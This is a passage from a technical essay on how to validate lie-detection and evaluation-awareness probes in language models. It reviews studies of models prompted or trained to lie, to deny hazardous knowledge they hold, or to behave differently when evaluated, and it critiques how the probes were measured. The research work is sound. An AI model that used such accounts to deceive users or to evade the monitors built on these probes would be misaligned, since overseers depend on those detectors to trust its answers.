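The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to 1, and the second requires one of them to be near 0. Let h be any binary feature of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana. Setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms 0, so the method's loss does not favor a probe that tracks truth over one that tracks h.

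Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla-70B and paired each with a randomly chosen opinion, positive or negative, from a character called Alice. Unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, which presumably made her opinion the likelier continuation. The probes could therefore have been tracking either her belief or likelihood.

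*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) avoids natural text because truth in such text is correlated with style, topic and frequency. It instead describes an artificial world in which every subject has exactly one correct attribute. This setup gives clean labels, but it can't show what a probe tracks in a model trained on ordinary text.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

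Researchers can also train a model to give wrong answers in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, the mistake is to accept sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 21 + 13 = 44.

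A probe trained on Alice's prompts could be tracking either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested their probes on Bob's prompts, using only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. On these questions, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the truth, and 0 means it follows Bob's answers.

Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the output. To choose a layer without using Bob's prompts, the team took the earliest one that satisfied

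AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

on the kind of prompt used for training. They adopted this rule partly because they had seen middle layers generalise better, so the choice was not entirely independent of the results.

They reported the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts with opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best method then had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap, calculated from the unrounded scores.

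Another probe, trained on Bob's prompts with the correct labels, recovered 98% of the gap, so the correct answers were still readable when the model was giving wrong ones.

These results separate truth from the model's output, and so from likelihood, because the model has learned to give Bob's wrong answer. They can't separate truth from what Alice would say, since Alice is always right. Separating those two would require models in which Alice also makes mistakes, but different ones from Bob's.

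Fine-tuning also affects how far the result applies to other models. Mallen and colleagues mostly trained a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights instead, the best method's recovery in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% across the models they compared. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) also reports evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

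### Personas that contradict the facts

When a persona comes from a prompt, researchers can check how the same model answers the same question without the persona. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test probes from earlier studies.

They wrote system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, for 15 personas whose views contradict the facts. Five could exist today, such as a flat-earther; five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five are historical, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. The prompts describe the persona ("You are a staunch conspiracy theorist") without giving instructions for answering particular questions.

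Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes/no questions in a short sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona, for a total of 8,916 answers. An automated judge and then the first author checked that the assistant's answer was right and that the persona's answer clearly contradicted it.

At first, von Klinski and colleagues scored each answer with the system prompt that had produced it still in place. On Llama, most of the older probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for ranking true answers above false ones. But all the true answers followed the assistant prompt and all the false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe that detected only the persona prompt would have had a perfect AUROC.

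They then placed both answers after the persona prompt, so the conspiracy theorist says either that the Moon landing was real or that the government filmed it on a secret set. The prompt no longer indicates which answer is true, and the persona makes the false answer more likely and more compliant. In the original data, the true answer was the more likely one in 83% of pairs on average.

### Three tests that set truth against a confound

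The shared persona prompt changes several things at once, so the team built three more datasets to examine possible confounds one at a time.

The likelihood test is a quiz in which false answers earn points. After 16 rounds, most with false answers, the model gets a new question, such as whether 11 is prime. In every pair of true and false answers, the false one was more likely. However, the prompt in the published example also includes the correct answer as a "factual assessment" just before the model replies. A probe could pass by detecting whether an answer agrees with that line.

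In the persona belief test, the model plays someone like Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her belief, so the true answer, 42, contradicts it without breaking an instruction.

Prompts in the compliance test require the answer to a sum in a particular format. If the prompt requires square brackets, the true answer to 7 + 6 is written as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]", so only the false answer complies. Other prompts require round brackets, so the type of bracket can't explain the result.

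The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe reads the model's activations as the model answers that question about its previous reply.

| What the probe trained on | Each answer's own prompt | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
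| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with reasons to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
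| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under the shared persona prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it ranked the true answer below the false one in about two-thirds of comparisons. Moving an answer to a prompt that didn't produce it might have caused the drop. To check, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead. These are agreement prompts, because truth, likelihood and compliance all predict higher scores for the true answers. The same probe scored 0.991, so it can handle answers moved from another prompt.

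Every older probe except one scored below chance on compliance. The exception scored 0.956, but this is not a success because the probe ranked answers backwards on the original data and on the persona belief test. Reversing it to correct this would lower its compliance score to 0.044.

Low likelihood may also explain some failures on compliance, since an answer in the wrong brackets can be improbable. But it can't explain the failures of the "Did you lie?" probe or the probe trained on facts in chat format, because both scored 1.000 on the likelihood test.

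A probe can respond to truth and still have an AUROC near 0 in the compliance test. Suppose truth adds t to a probe's score and compliance adds c, so that the true answers in this test score t and the false ones score c. If t = 1, c = 1.5 and individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC is almost exactly 0, although truth contributes two-thirds as much as compliance. An AUROC of 1 shows that t is larger than c, but c could still be substantial. Adding "[13]" and "(11)" to the test would complete the crossed design and let researchers estimate both t and c.

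### Forced-opposite questions

The compliance failures point to a problem in the probe's training data. When a user asks a model to state a fact, only a true statement complies with the request. A probe trained on such examples can learn to detect compliance instead of truth.

For their new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added "forced-opposite" questions, on which truth and compliance conflict. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training label for "Yes" is true, although that answer breaks the instruction, and the label for "No" is false. All three models gave the false answer more than 99% of the probability shared by the two answers, so truth also conflicts with likelihood on these questions.

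Affirmative statements, negated statements and forced-opposite questions have equal weight in the new training set, so two-thirds of true answers are compliant and one-third of false answers are. A difference of means would still include a third of the compliance vector, since p − q = 2/3 − 1/3. Logistic regression can reduce that share further, because a probe that relied heavily on compliance would misclassify answers to the forced-opposite questions.

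The team tested the changes separately on Llama, leaving out the new probe's third topic, chemical symbols:

| Version | Shared persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|
| Facts without chat format, read at the last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same facts, read at the end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

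Most of the improvement under the persona prompt came from reading a different token. Only the forced-opposite questions fixed the compliance test.

### How much the new probe shows

The new probe's training set opposes truth to both likelihood and compliance, so its perfect scores on those two tests are partly a check that training worked. The scores also show some generalisation, because the compliance test uses arithmetic and brackets that don't appear in the training set. The persona belief test is more independent, since no persona appears in training. However, the team designed the probe in response to the failures of the older ones, so testing it on new confounds would be fairer.

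The three tests also poorly predicted performance under the shared persona prompt. On Llama, the DolusChat probe had the worst compliance score, 0.032, but scored 0.901 with the persona prompt. Complying with a format may be different from complying with a persona.

The mismatch is even clearer in Gemma 4. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on both likelihood and persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. A probe computed from "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 0.257 on likelihood and 0.001 on persona belief, but 0.916 under the shared persona prompt.

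Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain. For example, the model may answer "Did you lie?" in character, since a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round would be lying. Nora's prompt may not reveal this because it explicitly allows the model to disagree with her. Researchers could compare "Did you lie?" with "Was your last statement factually correct?" under the same persona prompt. If the probe tracks sincerity, changing the question might restore the ranking.

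The new probe is not always the best. On Gemma 3, it scored 0.900 under the shared persona prompt and only 0.693 on the persona of a British wizard from Harry Potter. DolusChat scored 0.934 under the shared prompt.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

The wording of a reply is another confound, and none of the three tests isolates it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which a lie and an honest answer can be worded identically, since "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model does know.

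In one dataset, models answer hazardous questions and sometimes deny knowledge that they have shown elsewhere. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. Classifying a reply as a lie whenever it denied knowledge therefore gave an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest characters, and computed directions from the differences in activations between the two. They tested the directions on replies consisting only of "I do not know the answer." On Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest replies, and every persona direction scored within the range of random directions. With other replies, the directions had mostly picked up the wording of a denial.

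To look for knowledge itself, the team compared questions that a model can answer with questions that nobody can, and followed both with the same scripted denial. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth.

Even here, the questions differ when the replies are the same. A text classifier could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a replication with matched pairs. The direction might therefore respond partly to the kind of question.

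### Whose beliefs define truth

Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what the helpful assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They checked for this belief by sampling five answers to each question. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false claim can mislead a user whether or not the model was playing a role.

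This definition is reasonable for a detector of false content, but it is broader than the ordinary meaning of "lie". An actor who says that the Earth is flat isn't lying, and a detector that follows this definition would flag much of the fiction that users ask for. A developer who wants to detect deliberate deception needs a different definition.

The definition also leaves truth confounded with the assistant's default belief. The team discarded questions that the assistant got wrong, so the two match throughout the dataset, and the results can't show whether the new probe tracks truth or what the assistant would say. Testing the probe on questions where the assistant consistently repeats a misconception would separate them.

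For fictional personas, the correct label can differ from the answer in the persona's world. For example, the British wizard is asked whether a winged horse is a living animal. The correct label is "No", but in the wizard's world the answer is "Yes". Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the new probe does worst on fictional personas because language models' training text describes these worlds at length. The persona prompt may also change which world the question is about. If so, a lower score doesn't clearly mean the probe is wrong.

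Context often determines whether a sentence is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested truth probes on sentences such as "The children are wet", which has no truth value until the prompt describes a picture. The probes generally responded to relevant descriptions, as they should, but unrelated sentences and random characters often changed their scores too. A default belief is therefore easiest to define for general facts, whose truth doesn't depend on the conversation.

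It is also unclear how far a default belief survives role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) took statements that are false today and compared those a historical figure would have believed with those the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an invisible aether transmits light. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play the figures changed what it said but had little effect on its representation of truth, as measured by a truth probe. Still, for all 15 personas, the role lowered the probe scores of the believed falsehoods less than those of the rejected ones, so persona belief had some influence.

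Further training can change a model's default answers. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. On a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one, this training raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28 in Llama. Fine-tuning the model to play a historical figure raised the scores of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. If the retrained model also asserted the atrocity falsehoods by default, researchers who sampled its answers to define truth would count those falsehoods as honest. Researchers who use this definition therefore need to specify which version of the model supplies the default answers.

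## How many prompts and wordings a claim needs

A probe can pass its controls on one set of prompts and fail on another, because the prompts in a study are only a sample of those the researcher could have used. Adding more prompts doesn't help if they are all alike. Testing a hundred doses in the Tylenol template still shows only how a vector responds to one wording.

### Test items as a sample

Psychologists have the same problem with words. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, argued that researchers should analyse the words in an experiment as a sample of the language, just as they analyse the participants as a sample of people. If the analysis accounts only for the choice of people, a significant result suggests that new people would respond similarly to the same words, but not that the result would hold for other words.

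In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) give the example of a brain region that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". A researcher would like to conclude that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs, but the result may depend on those six words.

Testing more people makes this mistake worse. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderate variation between stimuli and compared the standard analysis with one that treats stimuli as a sample. The second analysis gave standardised effects that were on average 67% smaller with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but only 17% smaller with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. Extra participants make the estimated response to those stimuli more precise, but the standard analysis wrongly treats this as precision about the whole category.

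In Forster and Dickinson's simulations (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, 1976), tests that treated only the people or only the items as a sample could produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory estimates how much each part of a measurement procedure contributes to error, so researchers can see what they need more of. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains it with a writing test in which people answer essay prompts and raters score the essays. The people are the objects of measurement, and the prompts and raters are facets, meaning conditions of measurement that could have been different.

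Brennan's invented example has these variances:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between people | 0.25 |
| Person × prompt | 0.15 |
| Person × rater | 0.04 |
| Everything else that affects the ranking | 0.12 |

The person × prompt variance measures how much the differences between people change from one prompt to another. Prompts also differ in difficulty, but this doesn't affect how people rank if everyone answers the same prompts.

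The generalizability coefficient, written Eρ², is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It is 1 for a perfectly reliable ranking and 0 for one that contains only error. With one prompt and one rater, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.12) = 0.45. Using three raters divides the last two terms by 3 and raises the coefficient to 0.55. Using three prompts instead divides the 0.15 and the 0.12 by 3 and raises it to 0.66, so adding prompts improves reliability more than adding raters in this example.

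### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël applies this theory to probes for evaluation awareness, with language models in place of people. Researchers usually compute the direction as a difference of means between prompts framed as an evaluation and prompts framed as ordinary use. They then compare the probe's scores across models, for example to see whether larger models are more aware of being tested. In each study, the researchers have to choose how to word the two framings.

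Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and combined them into 36 pairs, each placed around identical task text. He computed a direction from every pair in four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and tested each direction on 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. He scored the directions as earlier studies had, by the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. Because of the absolute value, a direction that ranks the prompts backwards scores as well as one that ranks them correctly.

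The table shows three pairs with the same evaluation framing, in which an oversight team is monitoring the session. Only the deployment framing differs.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving an app's users | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
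| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies, by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek, reported trends in opposite directions. Both correlations fall inside this range, so different wording alone could produce such a disagreement.

A correlation based on four models could easily be noise. Even if every slope were random, all six evaluation framings would give both positive and negative correlations 83% of the time. Noël therefore split the test prompts in half 20 times and calculated the slopes separately on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which implies a reliability of 0.874 for the full set. The trend for a given pair of framings thus stays much the same on new test prompts, but it differs from pair to pair.

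The directions also depended more on the framings than on the task texts. Two directions computed from the same framings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different framings, the similarity was 0.37.

### Why more items hardly help

Noël attributes 0.8% of the variance in scores to the model. Most of the rest comes from the wording, the items and the ways they interact with each other and with the model. For k wordings, each a pair of framings, and n blocks of items, the reliability of a ranking of models is

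Eρ² = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

- M is the variance between models after averaging over all possible wordings and items.
- W is the model × wording variance, which is large when different wordings favour different models.
- I is the model × item variance, which is large when different items favour different models.
- R is the remaining variance that affects the ranking.

Noël divided the items into four blocks. Working backwards from his coefficients gives approximate values of W = 46, I = 3.4 and R = 33, in units where M = 1. With one wording and four blocks,

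Eρ² = 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 33/4) ≈ 0.018.

Other combinations give:

| Wordings, k | Four item blocks | Forty item blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

With one wording, using ten times as many items barely changes the result, because W isn't divided by n. Using ten wordings reduces the W term from 46 to 4.6. With many wordings, most of the remaining error comes from I, so the number of items starts to matter.

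*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same limit for benchmarks scored by a language model. If different judges favour different systems, you can remove the resulting error by adding judges but not by adding questions.

The low reliability applies to claims about wordings in general. Suppose a company always uses the same pair of framings and only wants to know how its models rank with that pair. The model × wording variance is then part of what the company wants to measure, so W moves into the numerator and the reliability becomes 47 / (47 + 3.4/4 + 33/4) ≈ 0.84. The same scores can therefore support a claim about that pair but provide almost no evidence about evaluation awareness in general.

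### Where the estimate of nine wordings comes from

Noël estimates that about nine wordings would reach a reliability of 0.80, a common target, but this assumes that the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models span 0.102, while their scores averaged over Noël's 36 pairs span only 0.023. With the approximate values above and four item blocks, nine wordings are enough only if M is about 27 instead of 1.

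With the measured variance and four item blocks, the coefficient can't exceed 0.541 however many wordings are used, because the term I/4 alone is too large. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take ten times as many items and nearly 300 wordings. If models of different sizes hardly differ in the quantity being measured, ranking them reliably takes a very large study, and the ranking may not be worth having.

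The estimate also treats the 36 pairs as independent, although each framing appears in six of them. When the analysis keeps the two sets of framings separate, the reliability of the full design is 0.257, less than half the value obtained by treating the pairs as independent. By that analysis, the comparison needs 56 evaluation framings instead of nine pairs. Nine is therefore an optimistic minimum for this kind of comparison, and other probes will need their own estimates.

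Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families. The correlation ranged from −0.622 to +0.999 with six sizes of Qwen3, and from −0.843 to +0.995 with four sizes of OLMo-2. The model accounted for 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. For OLMo-2, the formula gives ten wordings without any assumption about published scores.

### Directions without content

A score also needs a baseline, because the largest |AUROC − 0.5| over many layers is above zero even for a meaningless direction. Suppose such a direction's AUROC at each layer varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The median score is then about 0.05 for one layer and about 0.15 for the best of ten independent layers. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so searching 30 layers raises the baseline by less than searching 30 independent ones would, but it still raises it.

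To measure this baseline, Noël used a version of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Manek had computed a direction from 204 questions, each with two versions that swapped the answer letters. Noël kept the questions and the procedure but gave each pair a random sign:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, and sᵢ is +1 or −1. If every sign is +1, d is the original direction. With random signs, whatever distinguishes the two versions consistently tends to cancel out. He then took the best layer as before.

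These content-free directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values for the four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while content-free directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format. Manek's released code contains both formats and doesn't record which one produced the published scores. No model exceeded its baseline by two standard deviations in both formats; one did in the first format and two did in the second.

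Content-free directions do this well partly because the test prompts are easy to separate. The prompts labelled as testing are artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. This difference is much like the format confound Devbunova studied. A classifier given only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993. When two classes differ in so many ways, an arbitrary direction is likely to pick up some of the difference.

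Noël gives a rough formula for this. If δ is the difference between the class means and tr(Σ) is the total variance within a class, a random direction separates the classes by about

d′ = |δ| / √tr(Σ)

standard deviations, and its AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if |δ|² is 6% of tr(Σ), the AUROC is about 0.57. In Noël's data the formula predicted an average of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed value was 0.599.

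Randomly flipping the signs of the pair differences doesn't always remove the content. The average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n in size, so about that fraction of the consistent difference survives, and averaging shrinks the variation between pairs by the same factor. A sign-flipped direction therefore resembles the original about as much as the difference from a single pair does. In Manek's data that cosine similarity is only 0.138, so the control removes most of the content.

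In Noël's prompts, one task text is enough to recover a direction with a cosine of 0.9925. With these prompts, flipping signs would mostly return the original direction or its reverse, and both get the same score because the score uses an absolute value. Researchers who use this sign-flipping control should first check the cosine between the flipped and original directions.

### What the reanalysis left standing

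Chaudhary and colleagues found that evaluation-awareness scores rose with model size across 15 models, with a correlation of +0.600. Noël estimated how much of each score came from choosing the best layer and subtracted it. The correlation fell only to +0.561, because the correction was similar for small and large models. This was the only correction he could apply. Testing the scaling result against content-free directions would require Chaudhary and colleagues' original contrast prompts and new runs on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

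Manek also reported that the best layer's depth changes with model size. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and up to 83% in one model, while the best layer's AUROC changed little. Many layers score almost equally well, so small changes in the items decide which comes first. The depth may still change with model size, but the position of a single best layer is too unstable to show it.

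Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its small models scored unusually high, and they cited reports that benchmark questions had leaked into its training data. A leak and an unlucky wording could both give small models high scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish them. Varying the wording can help, because a leak should raise a model's score under any framing. In Noël's experiment, small models outscored large ones with 18 of the 36 pairs. This doesn't rule out a leak, but it shows that the pattern that led to the exclusion can depend on wording.

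### Do the wordings measure the same thing?

Noël's main estimates come from four models in one family. The share of variance due to the model depends on which models a study includes, and a more varied set might give a larger share. The 0.8% therefore can't be used to predict the share in other studies, although wording mattered more than the model in all three families.

He also designed the 36 pairs to be varied, and researchers might choose more similar ones in practice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to measure the same construct before an analysis treats differences between them as random error. Noël's framings probably do not. "Private everyday chat" differs from "monitored trial" in privacy and in whether a test is taking place, while "agent partway through a task" also introduces a longer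 job. Some of the model × wording variance may therefore come from real differences in how models represent privacy, monitoring and agentic work.

A study that uses one pair of prompts and reports the result as evaluation awareness still hasn't shown which of several things it measured. If the framings introduce different confounds, averaging over them mixes those confounds, so it would be better to vary privacy and monitoring separately in a crossed design. Averaging also can't remove a confound that all the framings share, such as vocabulary about tests.

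Published descriptions of the method leave out details such as which layers to search, which tokens to average and whether to shorten long prompts. Noël tried 12 versions consistent with those descriptions, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than wording or any other source. During the project, a change in how the prompt file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

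### Instruction pairs in deception probes

Natarajan and colleagues found that wording matters about as much for deception probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair (one honest, one deceptive), training facts, layer and choice of token, then measured AUROC on held-out examples from three datasets.

| Choice | Share of variance in AUROC, Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
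|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Noël's, because he asked how reliably a score ranks models, while Natarajan and colleagues compared probes within one model. Both studies still suggest adding more wordings before collecting more training text.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes different forms, each needing its own probe. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies. Across ten test datasets, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.689 with the standard pair and 0.721 with the best single alternative. Choosing the best type-specific pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

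That last figure is inflated because the researchers used the same data to pick the winners and to score them. To see how much of the advantage was luck, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance, so the differences between pairs are partly stable.

Stable differences would also appear if some wordings suited some datasets, whatever type of deception the wordings described. A better test used artificial datasets, each built around one known type. The matching probe ranked among the top three of 16 for eight of the types, compared with three expected by chance. This supports the view that type matters, but for the other eight types at least three other probes did better.

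Each type had only one instruction pair, so the effect of type can't be separated from the effect of wording. Writing five pairs for concealment and five for bluffing would separate them. If type matters more than wording, the five concealment probes should perform similarly to each other and differently from the bluffing probes. The team also wrote 34 pairs that vary the wording of a general instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the spread in performance among their probes would show how much wording matters when the type stays the same.

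### Dividing a fixed number of prompts

The same reasoning applies to the control prompts in a single model. Suppose a researcher can afford 500 confound-only prompts. Scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of 1 and between prompts within a template with a standard deviation of 2. For t templates with m prompts each, the standard error of the average is

√(1²/t + 2²/(tm)).

Five templates with 100 prompts each give a standard error of 0.46, while fifty templates with ten prompts each give 0.17. Treating all 500 prompts from the five templates as independent would give 0.10, less than a quarter of the correct 0.46. A researcher who uses only one template can't estimate the variation between templates.

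To compare two models, a researcher should calculate the difference between their scores separately for each wording. In the earlier table, the 7-billion-parameter model's score minus the smallest model's is +0.047, −0.028 and −0.054. The average is −0.012, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.13, so these three wordings can't show which model scores higher. Noël chose them to illustrate different trends, so the interval is only an example of the calculation.

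### What a study should report

A study that compares models, or claims that a direction tracks a property in general, should report:

- the full text of every wording, and which framings or templates the pairs share
- the score for each wording, since an average can hide a change of sign
- a standard error or reliability estimate that treats wordings as a sample
- the scores of content-free directions under the same procedure, including their spread
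- how the researchers chose the layer, and how far the best layer moves when they resample the items
- the exact prompt format, the tokens used and any shortening of the text

Noël had also recommended leaving the first and last layers out of the search. He withdrew this advice after a preplanned test on new wordings showed that the change in reliability could be anywhere from −0.283 to +0.244.

A study that uses only one wording can still report a useful result, but its claim should name that wording. "This direction separates monitored trials from private chats in Qwen2.5-7B" needs far less evidence than "Qwen2.5-7B represents being evaluated".
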